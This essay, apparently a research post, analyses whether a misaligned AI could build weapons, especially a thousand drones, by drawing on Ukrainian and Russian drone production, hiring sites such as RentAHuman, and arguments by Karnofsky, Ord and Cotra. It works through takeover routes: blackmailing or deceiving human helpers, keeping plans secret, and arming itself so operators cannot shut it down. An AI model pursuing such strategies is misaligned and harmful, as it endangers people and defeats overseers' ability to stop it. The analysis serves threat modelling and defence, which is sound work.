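Binder treats slow adoption as a delay of a few years, which hardly matters when nobody knows whether the necessary AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Cotra would answer that the AI industry adopts technology faster than hospitals do. Software is a good test, because programmers adopted AI about as fast as anyone could. In a 2026 note, Narayanan observed that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship software only moderately faster and still need human engineers. The engineers do the work that falls between tasks, which is hard to specify and therefore hard to hand over. This suggests that an industry can adopt AI quickly without quickly replacing its people.

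Still, rules and habits slow down organisations that follow them. An AI making weapons in secret would not wait for permission, although its suppliers would work at their usual pace.

Narayanan also thinks a human bottleneck is good, because people need enough points of contact with the process to control it. On this view, the need for people could last partly because governments and companies choose to keep it. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, the United States and China hold back superintelligence until 2040. Binder doubts that such restraint would last, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, the country that allowed it would become vastly richer, and some government would eventually allow it.

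### A stock of weapons and a lasting economy

Cotra and Lee were arguing about an economy that could run permanently without people, a far bigger project than building a thousand drones. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16 million drones in 2025, or roughly a thousand every half hour, although most were not weapons. Drones are also much easier to make than humanoid robots. Production of the small piloted drones used in Ukraine began in workshops, without proper factories, and grew to more than two million a year.

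Some workers might build one stock of weapons in a few weeks or months, while a lasting economy would have to keep replacing everything that wore out. Lee's forecast of fifty years is for the lasting economy, so it doesn't rule out an AI arming itself with human help sooner.

The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that an AI could kill everybody without robots, but would destroy itself too, because nobody would be left to keep the electricity on. Until it had an independent robot economy, an AI that wanted to survive would have a strong reason to keep its workers alive, but much less reason not to threaten them with weapons. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and stay firmly in control while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

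A single stock of drones does not last, however, because drones crash, their batteries age and opponents learn to jam them. An AI that planned one sudden attack could ignore this, but one that wanted to guard a data centre or hold territory for years would need repairs and replacements, and people or robots to provide them. The longer it had to fight, the more its needs would resemble those of the economy that Cotra and Lee were arguing about.

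## The case that human help is easy to obtain

An AI may not have to wait for better robots to build its drones, because it could get people to do the work. People work for strangers all the time, often without asking what the work is for. On this view, an AI might depend on human helpers for decades, but that would protect almost nobody because helpers are easy to find.

### Power through words

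*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022) explains how AI systems could be dangerous without bodies. Karnofsky imagines systems that are no cleverer than people, each able to do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer could do. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first such AI could also run several hundred million copies of it, equivalent to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, for about a year. Karnofsky asks readers to picture a huge number of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, and argues that people would be right to worry about them even though they couldn't touch anything on Earth.

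The AI systems could earn money through research and trading, operate robots remotely, and recruit human allies to rent property for them. Karnofsky thinks they could win these allies by manipulation, deception or blackmail, or by sincerely promising to treat them well once AI was in charge. The essay assumes that the AI systems want to overthrow humanity and work together to do it, so its argument covers only what they could do.

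The philosopher Toby Ord thinks an AI would not need robots to seize control. Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from Ord's book *The Precipice*, points out that the most damaging people in history, such as Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan, used words to convince millions of others to fight for them and did not rely on their own physical strength. An AI can use words too. Ord imagines an AI that steals money online and gains helpers through payment, blackmail and propaganda until it is as powerful as a well-resourced criminal underworld. Human criminals have already used each of these methods with only the internet.

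Ord's examples are good evidence that one person can direct millions of others without doing the physical work, but weaker evidence that an AI could do the same. Many people have tried to raise armies by persuasion and failed, and the three leaders Ord cites also had officers and police to deal with anyone who refused. But an AI that wanted only a thousand drones would not need millions of followers, so it could succeed while being far less persuasive than Stalin.

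One of Lucas Pfeifer's readers made a blunter version of the argument. The reader agreed with him that most kinds of power require human cooperation, but said that cooperation is easy to get by paying people, and that robots could gradually take over the work without anyone ever having to think they were helping to destroy humanity. Pfeifer thought it very unlikely that large numbers of people would take orders from a machine to harm their own communities. Another reader replied that people already riot because of what they see on social media. The comparison is loose, because an algorithm may determine what rioters read, but they are not following its orders when they riot.

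Eliezer Yudkowsky's scheme for building nanotechnology requires only one person, who could be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled" into mixing the proteins. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, an online discussion from 2014, repeats the scheme and includes a request for others. An AI could also employ people openly.

### Payment

Since February 2026, AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for a user) have been able to hire people through the website RentAHuman. The site suggests tasks such as inspecting a shop or collecting a package, and advertises more than 787,000 profiles. Workers list their skills and hourly rates and receive cryptocurrency when they finish a job, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*.

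*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent gains all the physical abilities of the people it hires, such as driving cars and moving objects, so it could commit physical crimes as well as digital ones. The tasks the paper found on the site were more ordinary, and included tasting a food product and surveying the quality of a high school in Haiti.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 job listings publicly visible on the site one day in February 2026. At least 99 were posted through channels meant for software, although a person may have been directing the software. The median pay was $25 per worker, and the median number of applications per job was 29. Workers had no reliable way to tell whether their employer was a person or an AI, because the site labelled almost every employer as human, including the employers for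 all 99 jobs posted through the software channels.

Some of the jobs involved creating fraudulent accounts or impersonating someone. People did this kind of work long before AI agents could ask them to. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found about 30 per cent of the jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelancing site, involved online abuse.

In RentAHuman's first weeks, employers marked only 37 of its 303 jobs as completed, and 35 of those had no record of a worker taking the job. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a job, sent proof and was never paid. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that its writer earned nothing either. The site evidently had enough willing workers but too few serious employers, which should make it easier for an AI with money to hire help.

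But someone who will photograph a shop for $25 may not be willing to fit an explosive charge to a drone. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) also notes that an agent on the site is usually working for a company or a developer, so there is normally a person to ask what the job is for.

### Deception and coercion at a drone factory

A factory in the Alabuga Special Economic Zone, near the Russian town of Yelabuga, is a much closer comparison to an AI's thousand drones. It builds Russian versions of the Shahed, an Iranian long-range drone that explodes on impact. Faragasso and Albright (2024) found in *Youth Exploited for Military Drone Production at the Alabuga Special Economic Zone* that when the factory was short of workers, its managers raised salaries, used students of high-school age and recruited foreigners under false pretences.

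In October 2024 Associated Press reporters interviewed some of these foreigners for *Africans recruited to work in Russia say they were duped*. Social media advertisements had promised young African women a free plane ticket, money and a work-study programme in fields like catering. Some learned only after they arrived that they would be assembling attack drones. One woman told the reporters, "I don't really know how to make drones." By then about 200 African women were working at the plant, alongside Russian vocational students as young as 16.

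The women soon realized that they were assembling drones, so the managers needed other ways to keep them there. The women described constant surveillance, monitored messages and managers who encouraged them to inform on each other. The plant also deducted the cost of flights and housing from their wages. An AI could write misleading advertisements as easily as the recruiters did, but it could not easily stop workers from leaving once they found out what the job was. To do that, it would need more human helpers to act as guards.

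Inexperienced workers may also build worse weapons. The Associated Press analysed about 2,000 Shahed attacks from the summer of 2024 onwards and found that about 95 per cent of the drones hit no discernible target. David Albright, a former UN weapons inspector, suspected that poor craftsmanship was part of the reason. Better Ukrainian air defences or Russia's use of decoys without warheads could also explain the figure.

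The plant's North Korean workers are a clearer case of coercion. *Human Rights Abuses in Drone Production at Yelabuga* (Cha and Kim, 2026) describes how the North Korean government rents out its citizens, controls whether they may leave and collects most of their wages. Satellite-image analysts at CSIS cited reports of up to 12,000 North Korean workers and engineers at the plant. *Russia employs thousands of North Koreans to build combat drones* (The Insider, 2026) reports that international sanctions monitors put the number as high as 25,000 across Russia's drone industry. Coercion also helps to keep the work secret. Cha and Kim report that managers have threatened the Russian students with fines if they tell their families what they build.

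Only a government could coerce workers on this scale. An AI acting alone could more plausibly threaten a few people. Karnofsky suggests that it might choose political leaders, or the heads of companies that run many AI systems, because they already control large resources. The AI would not need to coerce a leader's soldiers or employees, because they would think they were following ordinary orders. But a blackmailed president could call on police and intelligence services, and would have a strong reason to do so.

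### Working openly for an AI

An AI doesn't need force or lies if people will take the job anyway. Arms companies hire plenty of people who know they are making weapons, and even Alabuga has some workers like this. Its vocational school advertised its graduates as experts in drone production, and one woman told the Associated Press that she loved working there because the pay was good and she met new people.

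Openly working for an AI is much less common. RentAHuman's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator mentions an AI-managed laundromat, one of several experiments to learn how agents hire workers, spend money and recover when something goes wrong. Running a laundromat is very different from running a drone factory, but the experiment suggests that some people will accept an AI as their manager when the work is familiar.

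A participant in the 2014 discussion doubted that an AI chief executive would really control a company. He or she said it could negotiate a merger but couldn't hire scientists and tell them to mass-produce nerve gas. Another answered that an AI running a company like Google could buy many of the world's makers of battle robots without giving a reason, and that outsiders would probably think of reasons for it.

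These two positions are compatible. Employees generally obey orders that resemble the rest of their job, so an order to make nerve gas would alarm a search engine's staff, but an order to acquire another company would not. A drone manufacturer's employees are the least likely to object to building drones. But such a company also has owners, auditors and customers, and an army would notice if a thousand drones it had paid for were delivered to someone else.

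### How long the secret would last

Suppose that each person who knows about an AI's plan has a 1 per cent chance per year of exposing it, deliberately or by accident, and that these chances are independent. If *n* people know, the probability that the plan stays secret for a year is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.7 per cent for 500 workers and about 95 per cent for five.

Time matters as much as the number of people. Five people who have to keep the secret for ten years succeed about 61 per cent of the time, the same as 50 people who have to keep it for one year.

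The figure of 1 per cent is only an illustration, and the physicist David Robert Grimes arrived at much lower ones in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He based his estimates on three secrets that had come out: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, revealed by Edward Snowden; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and a scandal over unreliable forensic evidence at the FBI. The estimates ranged from about four in a million to about one in 4,000 per person per year. Grimes wanted to show that very large conspiracies are implausible. If NASA had faked the Moon landings, for example, more than 400,000 people would have had to keep quiet, and the hoax would probably have come out within four years. But the same estimates imply that a conspiracy of a few hundred people is fairly safe from exposure.

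| Informed people | Secret for a year, if each has a 1% chance of exposing it | If 1 in 4,000 | If 4 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 61% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 5,000 | Almost 0% | 29% | 98% |

Critics objected that Grimes could study only conspiracies that had failed, which makes secrets look harder to keep than they are. Other problems with the data have the opposite effect. For the surveillance programme, Grimes counted about 30,000 people, roughly the agency's whole staff, but most of them probably didn't know about it. If only 300 had known, the estimated chance of a leak per person would rise a hundredfold, to about one in 2,500. The Tuskegee researchers published results in medical journals, so their study was hardly a secret in the usual sense. Three cases are also too few to show much about how an AI's helpers would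 behave.

The leak at Alabuga suggests that the lowest estimate is too low for a weapons factory. The plant had just under 900 workers in 2023, when internal documents leaked. If each worker had a four-in-a-million chance of leaking in a year, the chance of any leak that year would have been less than 0.4 per cent. But one leak can't establish a rate, and other countries had strong reasons to look for information about this factory.

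*Petty theft case exposes North Korean worker at key Russian drone facility* (Sokolin, 2026) reports that a court in Yelabuga convicted a North Korean man of stealing a credit card and spending $133 with it. The case unintentionally revealed that he worked at the drone plant.

The calculation also leaves out unaware helpers, who might become suspicious. Suppose an AI has five accomplices and 495 unaware workers, and each unaware worker has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of working out the secret and reporting it. The chance of keeping the secret for a year then falls from 95 per cent to about 58 per cent. An AI that relied on unaware helpers would therefore need them to be very incurious, or to see too little of the project to work it out.

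Exposure matters only if somebody then stops the project, and Alabuga is still recruiting more than two years after the Associated Press investigation. Radio Azattyk's *«15 квот для Таласской области»* reports that recruitment notices have appeared in universities in Kyrgyzstan. NV's *Russia lures African women with fake career programs to build drones* (2026) describes a November investigation that found recruiters still present the jobs as career and educational opportunities. The plant once planned to make 6,000 drones a year by 2025, but Cha and Kim report that it can now make more than 5,500 a month. Bad publicity hasn't closed the factory because the Russian government wants the drones. An AI without a government behind it could not expect the same protection.

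### What payments and orders reveal

Screening job descriptions can catch jobs that look suspicious, but a harmful plan can include errands that look harmless to both the hiring site and the worker. People who think human help would be hard to get point out that an AI would leave evidence, such as payment records, whenever it hired someone or bought something. RentAHuman also holds an employer's money until the worker finishes the job, which gives the site a chance to check what the job is. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple rules for screening the job descriptions, and the rules flagged 52 of the 303 jobs with only one false alarm. The site was not using any such screening at the time.

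Pfeifer argued that an algorithm that amassed wealth should eventually set off warnings at banks. He added that money is useful only when someone spends it, and that governments could act against the purpose it is spent on. The second argument is stronger, because many legitimate businesses also make money quickly, while sellers of explosives and military equipment usually have to check their customers.

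Large orders also attract attention, but what counts as large depends on the product. An order for a thousand ordinary drones might not seem strange to a manufacturer, given how many the world makes, but an order for a thousand warheads would be very strange from anyone but an army.

These checks work only as well as governments enforce them. North Korean workers abroad earned up to $800 million for their government over the past year, in violation of UN Security Council resolutions, according to the monitors' report that The Insider describes. Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, employs thousands of these workers.

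### Weapons that armies already own

An AI that gained control of an army's existing weapons could avoid most of these checks. Karnofsky expects companies and governments to put AI in charge of more and more equipment, perhaps including military drones and aircraft, because AI is useful. If AI systems operated many of these weapons, they could defend territory or make a deal with a government to do so. People would still have to maintain the weapons, but the army would already employ people to do this.

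This was the danger that Pfeifer wanted to prevent by asking countries not to build intelligent weapons. One reader replied that if an AI used its weapons in a way its operators didn't want, they would try to stop it. If they eventually succeeded, the AI might have caused a terrible disaster, but it would not have killed everyone. If they could never stop it, the AI would have been capable enough to get weapons for itself. The reader concluded that in both cases, giving the AI weapons would not have decided whether humanity survived.

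Even if the dilemma is correct, it applies only to extinction. The reader accepted that access to weapons could affect whether serious harm occurred on a smaller scale. If an AI killed 100,000 people before its operators regained control, it would still count under the dilemma as an AI that people could stop. Most governments would still think keeping weapons away from such a system was worth a great deal of effort. Pfeifer also pointed out that weapons can destroy a city in a day, while social and economic changes usually take months or years. People would have much less time to correct a mistake involving weapons.

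The dilemma is less convincing than it looks, even for extinction, because it assumes that an AI is already either stoppable or unstoppable before it has any weapons. Weapons could make a stoppable AI unstoppable. Operators may be able to shut down an unarmed AI by cutting the power to its data centre, but not if a thousand drones are guarding the building. Karnofsky similarly argues that an AI with its own headquarters could become dangerous enough that people would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

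The dilemma also leaves out how long it would take an AI to arm itself. As Pfeifer points out, people are more likely to catch a long operation. An AI that could eventually get a thousand drones on its own might need years, and its operators might still be able to switch it off before then. If an army gave it the drones, the operators would not have those years to act.

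## How much human labour weapons production takes today

The number of people needed to build a thousand drones, and the time they take, would matter a great deal if an AI had to arm itself before its operators switched it off. Ukraine offers some of the best evidence, because it makes small attack drones by the million and its companies talk fairly openly about how they work. On one company's production line, nine people can assemble a thousand drones in about 50 hours, but they rely on parts from abroad and on soldiers to prepare and fly the drones.

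### How many drones Ukraine and Russia make

The statistics collection *Ukraine's Defense Tech Industry* (Savchii and Schönborn, 2026) estimates that Ukraine made 2,000 drones in 2022, 600,000 in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Figures for 2026 disagree. *Why Ukraine's defense industry may have hit a ceiling* (Meduza, 2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, says Ukraine expects to make about 7 million. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that four months earlier President Zelensky had said the country was already making 10 million a year and wanted to reach 20 million.

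The president may have been describing what factories could make with enough funding. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* puts the industry's capacity for small piloted attack drones alone at more than 8 million a year.

Purchases are a third thing to count. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reports that the defence ministry's procurement agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. That is a rise of about 270 per cent, not 370 as the headline says, and it covers only one agency's deliveries rather than national production. Charities and individual military units also buy drones, and some brigades build their own. According to KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026), drones built inside brigades never appear in the statistics.

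Figures for Russia come largely from leaks and Ukrainian sources. In 2025 the factory at Yelabuga was assembling about 5,000 Shahed drones a month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Fire Point builds 100 attack drones every day, all day*, close to the more recent CSIS estimate of over 5,500. UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000* reports another 3,000 jet-powered drones a month. Vivdych (2026), in *Russia’s secret drone math*, describes leaked documents about a carbon fibre plant that could supply 28,000 more drone bodies a year by 2029, raising output of Shahed-type drones by 78 per cent. Those two numbers imply that Russia now makes about 36,000 such drones a year, little more than half what the CSIS estimate implies for Yelabuga alone.

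Even with errors this large, a thousand drones is a small order. Ukraine makes that many in about an hour and a quarter, at a rate of 7 million a year.

Estimates of how many companies make them also vary. KSE Institute found at least 150 active in Ukraine, while Savchii and Schönborn give 500 for aerial systems. Just Security also gives more than 500, but considers only 40 to 50 to be market leaders. General Cherry, one of the larger makers, says it produces over 100,000 drones a month, according to РБК-Україна's *Понад 100 000 на місяць*. Over a year, that would be about a sixth of the 7 million. At the other extreme, OPB's *Ukraine’s DIY drone makers are helping fighters on the front lines* (2025) describes a workshop in a basement flat in Kyiv, where one of the makers knew of at least 15 others like it in the city.

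These figures support the claim that producing weapons in dangerous numbers depends on an industrial supply chain, since even the basement workshop uses bought parts. But they weaken Lucas Pfeifer's argument that an AI would need a sophisticated factory, which people would probably notice. To make small drones, an AI could use several workshops that look like ordinary electronics businesses or flats.

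### Drones per worker

*A drone made every three minutes* (Volynskyi, 2026) describes how the Ukrainian company Vyrii Industries reorganised its assembly work. One person used to build four to six drones a day. Now nine people work in a line, each doing one step, and they finish a drone every three minutes. Over an eight-hour day that makes 160 drones, or about 18 per person. Each drone takes 27 minutes of assembly labour, about a quarter to a third of what it took before.

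Vyrii achieved this mostly by dividing the job into steps, as factories have done for centuries. The company's account of the change doesn't mention robots. The labour needed to build one weapon can fall several-fold without automation, with people still doing all the work.

The nine people on the line are only part of the company, and other drones take much longer to build.

| Workplace | People | Output | Drones per person per year |
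|---|---|---|---|
| Vyrii, one assembly line, 2026 | 9 | One every three minutes | About 4,400 |
| Vyrii, whole company, 2024 | 58 | About 46,000 a year, judging by its revenue | About 790 |
| Fire Point, long-range drones | 429 in 2024 | About 36,000 in 2025 | About 84 |
| Quantum Frontline Industries, plan for the end of 2026 | 200 | 10,000 a year | 50 |
| Yelabuga, Shahed drones | Up to 12,000 North Koreans, plus others | About 66,000 a year | About 5 |

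The first row assumes 250 eight-hour days. The second divides Vyrii's $23 million in revenue by $500, the average price of a small piloted drone, although Vyrii also sells other products. Both figures come from Savchii and Schönborn. Fire Point's ratio is probably too high because it divides one year's output by the number of staff the year before, when the company was smaller.

The fourth row comes from RFE/RL's *Everyone Wants Ukraine's Drones*, a report from a German-Ukrainian plant near Munich. The plant's drone weighs about four kilograms, resists jamming and can deliver supplies or drop explosives. Around 60 people worked there at the time, assembling parts by hand at metal tables and testing cameras and guidance systems on laptops. The output of 10,000 drones a year and the staff of 200 are both planned figures.

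Yelabuga's figure is the least reliable because it depends on unconfirmed reports of the number of North Koreans there, some of whom may not build drones. A Shahed also weighs about 200 kilograms, so one worker would likely make fewer of them than of drones that fit in a backpack.

Official headcounts can also be misleading. Savchii and Schönborn list TAF Industries with 71 employees and revenue of $130 million. If all of that revenue came from $500 drones, TAF would have sold more than 3,600 drones per employee per year. It also sells jammers and reconnaissance aircraft, but many of the people who build its products are probably not among the 71.

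The number of drones assembled per worker varies so much between factories that it is a poor basis for estimating the whole country's assembly workforce. Assembling 7 million drones a year would take about 1,600 people at the rate of Vyrii's line, but 140,000 at the rate planned near Munich.

The lower figures apply to an AI that wants a thousand small drones, because it could choose the drone that is easiest to build. It could also hire almost anyone to assemble them. Vyrii let visitors to a technology conference try individual assembly steps, and Fox News found former students and office workers assembling attack drones around the clock in hidden factories near Lviv. All of these plants need people for some of the work, but an AI would not need many people, or people with rare skills, for final assembly.

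### Whether workers are what Ukraine is short of

Ukraine, a country fighting for its survival, is a good place to see whether labour is the limiting factor in weapons production. It is short of workers. Meduza lists a lack of skilled people, many of whom have gone abroad or are at the front, among the reasons the industry may stop growing. One large defence company in Kyiv has more than 700 unfilled technical posts, according to Just Security, and over 120,000 engineers and IT specialists have left the country since 2022.

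The army competes with arms makers for workers. In РБК-Україна's *Дефіцит кадрів в ОПК зростає* (2026), Anastasiia Mishkina, who runs an association of private arms makers, objects to a new rule that lets companies protect 95 per cent of their staff from conscription. The government had first proposed 85 per cent, and the industry wants 100.

Money seems to be at least as scarce as labour, however. KSE Institute attributes the slow growth of Ukraine's overall defence production in 2025 largely to how much the government could afford to buy. Meduza also reports that Russian air strikes make landlords reluctant to rent buildings to drone companies. In Russia, the planned carbon fibre plant suggests that a shortage of materials may be limiting production of the larger drones.

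The shortage is also mainly of engineers and technicians, and a capable AI could do part of their work itself through a computer. If it supplied the engineering and hired ordinary people for the assembly, it would face a different labour market from the one Ukraine's companies complain about.

Ukraine's workers also differ from an AI's helpers in why they do the work. At the plant near Munich, most of the staff are Ukrainian. They work 10 to 12 hours a day, six days a week, and a manager told RFE/RL that he hardly has to explain why when he asks them to come in at the weekend. They work so hard because they know what they are making and for whom. Knowing that they are building weapons therefore doesn't always lead people to refuse. But few people would work weekends to build an AI's private arsenal, so the AI would have to pay them well or convince them that the drones were for a cause they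 believed in.

### Where the parts come from

Assembly takes so little time because most of the work is done in making the parts. Savchii and Schönborn report how much of each main component Ukraine makes itself and how much it could make within a year.

| Component | Made in Ukraine now | Possible within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Airframes | 85% | 100% |
| Radio control links | 70% | 100% |
| Analogue video transmitters | 55% | 100% |
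| Flight and speed controllers | 25% | 75% |
| Thermal cameras | 14% | 90% |
| Electric motors | 12% | 50% |

Almost 89 per cent of Ukrainian drone producers depend on Chinese components, according to Just Security, although 80 per cent also use some Ukrainian ones. In a separate study, the Snake Island Institute describes the whole market as import-dependent. Ukraine has had strong reasons to make its own parts for four years, so an AI is unlikely to build an independent supply chain quickly or without being noticed.

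The imported parts tend to come from the stages that use the most machinery:

- Chip plants are among the most automated factories in the world, with machines carrying the silicon from one step to the next while technicians keep the equipment running. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, but a small drone can fly with ordinary ones, which many companies sell.
- Machines also do much of the work of making small electric motors. The strong magnets inside them are a narrower bottleneck, because China makes most of the world's supply. A motor made in Ukraine may therefore still depend on China.
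- Battery cells come off highly automated production lines, mostly in East Asia. Connecting the cells into a pack is simpler, and small workshops can do it.
- Explosives come from chemical plants that keep people away from the dangerous steps as far as possible. There are few such plants. In the European Union, one Polish company, Nitro-Chem, has long been the only large producer of TNT.

Final assembly and testing, by contrast, involve hundreds of companies and a lot of manual work. At Vyrii, an inspector checks every drone at the end of the line and returns any faulty one to the person who built it.

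At most of the stages with the fewest suppliers, workers would not learn what they were helping to make. A technician at a motor factory in China cannot tell whether a motor will go into a racing drone or a weapon, since the same motor may be used in either. If anyone stopped an AI at these stages, it would probably be a government restricting sales. Just Security reports that supplies from China have been tightening since 2023. Ukraine has still made millions of drones, and the parts for a thousand would be much harder to notice than the parts for seven million.

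Explosives are the exception, because they have few suppliers and the people handling them know what they are. This supports the earlier suggestion that inspectors should watch explosives sellers more closely than drone makers.

The claim that weapons depend on large, visible factories is much stronger for larger weapons, such as advanced missiles, which an AI could not get from a basement. Lockheed Martin, one of the world's biggest arms companies, made only about 600 of its most advanced Patriot interceptor missiles in a year, at more than $3 million each. Ukraine's forces used about 700 in four winter months.

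### Factories without people, and humanoid robots

Some factories run with almost nobody inside. Fanuc, a Japanese company that makes industrial robots, has used robots to build other robots for more than two decades, in workshops it can leave unattended for weeks. But people still design the products, bring in materials and repair what breaks. The factory also makes the same few products repeatedly, which suits automation.

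Drone factories have to keep changing their designs, because jamming methods can become useless within a month as the other side adapts, and the drones have to change too. Vyrii counts the ability to switch quickly between configurations among the advantages of its production line. A person can learn a new step by watching a colleague, but on a fully automatic line someone would have to redesign the tools and reprogram the machines.

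Humanoid robots could in principle combine the two, since a robot that learned like a person could take on a new task without the need for a new machine. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research laboratory for the safety of AI-controlled robots, explain that this does not yet work reliably because the AI models that control robots still need adapting to each task and type of body. In tests of how well they generalise, models trained on large and varied collections of robot data fail at handling tasks they have not seen before, and they do worse with unfamiliar objects and instructions.

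There are exceptions, such as π0.5, a model that can work in kitchens and bedrooms it has never seen. But it needed broad training data, including recordings from many other robots and subtask labels that people wrote by hand. According to Alt and colleagues, most industrial work that involves touching things still requires safety fences around the robot. These fences make it hard for people and robots to share a production line like Vyrii's.

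Humanoid robots may do less work than their growing shipments suggest. Some do production work, such as those in Chinese sewing factories, but buyers in earlier years mostly wanted them for research or marketing. A factory that replaced nine assemblers with humanoids would also need someone to keep replacing the robots' hands, which don't last long.

For now, the evidence supports the claim that robots can't do every step. This is because people can assemble drones so easily that visitors to a conference can try it, and so cheaply that companies have little reason to solve the hard robotics problem of automating the work.

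### How much of the design AI does

There is more evidence of AI being used in Ukrainian weapons than of AI being used to design them. KSE Institute describes a shift towards software that recognises targets, helps drones navigate without GPS and coordinates attacks by several drones at once. It also notes that AI in this sector is still mainly "human-in-the-loop". Savchii and Schönborn similarly treat AI as a type of product, used for navigation, targeting and detecting threats. Neither source gives the share of design work that AI does.

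Ukrainian engineers work alongside combat units, receive data on how their drones perform and send modified versions back within weeks. Just Security reports that some brigades rework up to half of the drones they receive before using them. An AI could read the data and rewrite the software, perhaps faster than any engineer, but people would still have to fly the drones where an enemy was trying to jam them and repair by hand the ones that failed.

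An AI that wanted drones for a single surprise attack could skip much of this work by copying a design that already works. The United States recovered Shaheds from Ukraine's battlefields and produced its own cheap version within months. Copying is a much weaker strategy in a long conflict because designs can quickly become outdated. Some Ukrainian units wait months for equipment that is out of date when it arrives.

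### The people who prepare and fly them

CSIS estimates that a typical small-drone mission takes three to six people, but better-organised crews can do a lot with fewer. Just Security reports that one night in March, two Ukrainians used small interceptor drones to shoot down 23 Shaheds in a single engagement. That is about 12 Shaheds per person, although the crew could launch its interceptors one after another.

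Launching many drones at once takes more people. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian airfields simultaneously with 117 small drones, and Zelensky said each had its own pilot. Lorries carried the drones most of the way, and Russian news outlets reported that the drivers did not know what was inside. If so, the drivers unknowingly delivered weapons almost to their targets. But the intelligence service that organised the attack also had a government's backing and many people who knowingly prepared and flew the drones.

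Savchii and Schönborn report that 20 to 50 per cent of missions with small piloted attack drones hit their target, depending on the operator's experience, so an attacker needs two to five drones for each hit. An AI that could fly as well as an experienced pilot would remove most of the need for human pilots and hit more targets with the same number of drones. Somebody would still have to fit the explosive and put the drone in position.

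Most of these drones destroy themselves when they hit, so the labour goes into replacing them rather than repairing them. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, estimates that a Ukrainian brigade uses several hundred small attack drones a month and would need about 2,500. At 2,500 a month, an AI would use up its thousand drones in 12 days.

Robots are taking over some of the work of moving supplies and evacuating the wounded. In 2025 Ukraine made an estimated 15,000 ground robots, up from about 1,000 the year before, and used 90 per cent of those it deployed for these tasks. KSE Institute advises investors to look for ground robots that are better at loading and unloading without help, which suggests that people still do much of that work.

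### Counting everyone else

Assembly workers and launch crews are easy to count, but miners, chip technicians, motor makers and lorry drivers along the supply chain also contribute a little labour to each drone. Savchii and Schönborn give headcounts for Ukrainian manufacturers, but those do not include the Chinese workers who make the parts.

The price of a drone puts a rough ceiling on the human labour needed to make it. A $500 price has to cover the wages of everyone along the supply chain. If they earned $5 an hour on average, $500 could pay for at most 100 hours of work. A thousand drones would then take at most 100,000 hours, or about 50 people working for a year. The true amount is probably well below that, because the price also covers energy, machinery and profit. Volunteers, subsidies or an explosive charge not included in the price would raise it.

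Fifty person-years of work is not much, but it might come from tens of thousands of people who each spend a tiny part of the year on the AI's parts, rather than from 50 people working full-time. The AI would not necessarily depend on each of them. If one battery supplier refused the order, another would probably take it, but if the only supplier of some material refused, the whole project could stop.

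Ajeya Cotra's proposed map of where the world still needs people would help tell these cases apart, and it is the most important study this dispute still lacks. A version for weapons would need to record how many people each stage of production takes, how long production could continue without them, how easily other people could replace them, and how many of them know what they are making. Ordinary industry statistics can't supply that last number, because companies report how many workers they employ but not what they have told those workers.

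## The comparison with a dangerous commander of a human army

An AI that needs people to arm and launch its thousand drones resembles a tyrant or a reckless general, who also needs others to do the killing. Toby Ord drew a similar comparison to show how much power can be gained through words, but the comparison can also be reassuring. Over thousands of years of living with dangerous commanders, societies have learned to divide command among several officers, teach soldiers that they may refuse unlawful orders, and put coup plotters on trial. According to this argument, an AI that depends on the same soldiers and workers poses no new kind of threat, so the existing defences should work against it.

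An AI would start from a weaker position than a general, who has rank, a legal claim to obedience and officers who have known him for years. The AI would have to gain similar authority and trust or rely on a human who already had them. Soldiers who might follow a popular general into a coup would probably hesitate to follow an AI.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar expect AI to make coups much easier, but they agree with this account of the past. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), they write that "even dictators rely on others to maintain their power", and that people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on rulers.

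That check has often failed, since tyrants have killed tens of millions of people despite it. How reassuring the comparison is depends on when soldiers actually refuse and whether an AI would face the same refusals.

### Why soldiers obey or refuse together

A commander can lose an army because soldiers refuse an order, desert or follow a rival officer. In February 1936 more than a thousand Japanese soldiers, led mostly by lieutenants and captains, assassinated political and military leaders and occupied large parts of central Tokyo. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) describes how senior officers who had seemed sympathetic withdrew their support after the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt. The rebel officers' soldiers then deserted them, and the revolt was over within four days.

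Support can collapse this fast because each soldier's decision depends on what the others seem likely to do. The political scientist Naunihal Singh developed this idea in *Seizing Power* (2014). According to his Naval War College staff profile, the book draws on 300 hours of interviews and a statistical analysis of 471 coup attempts.

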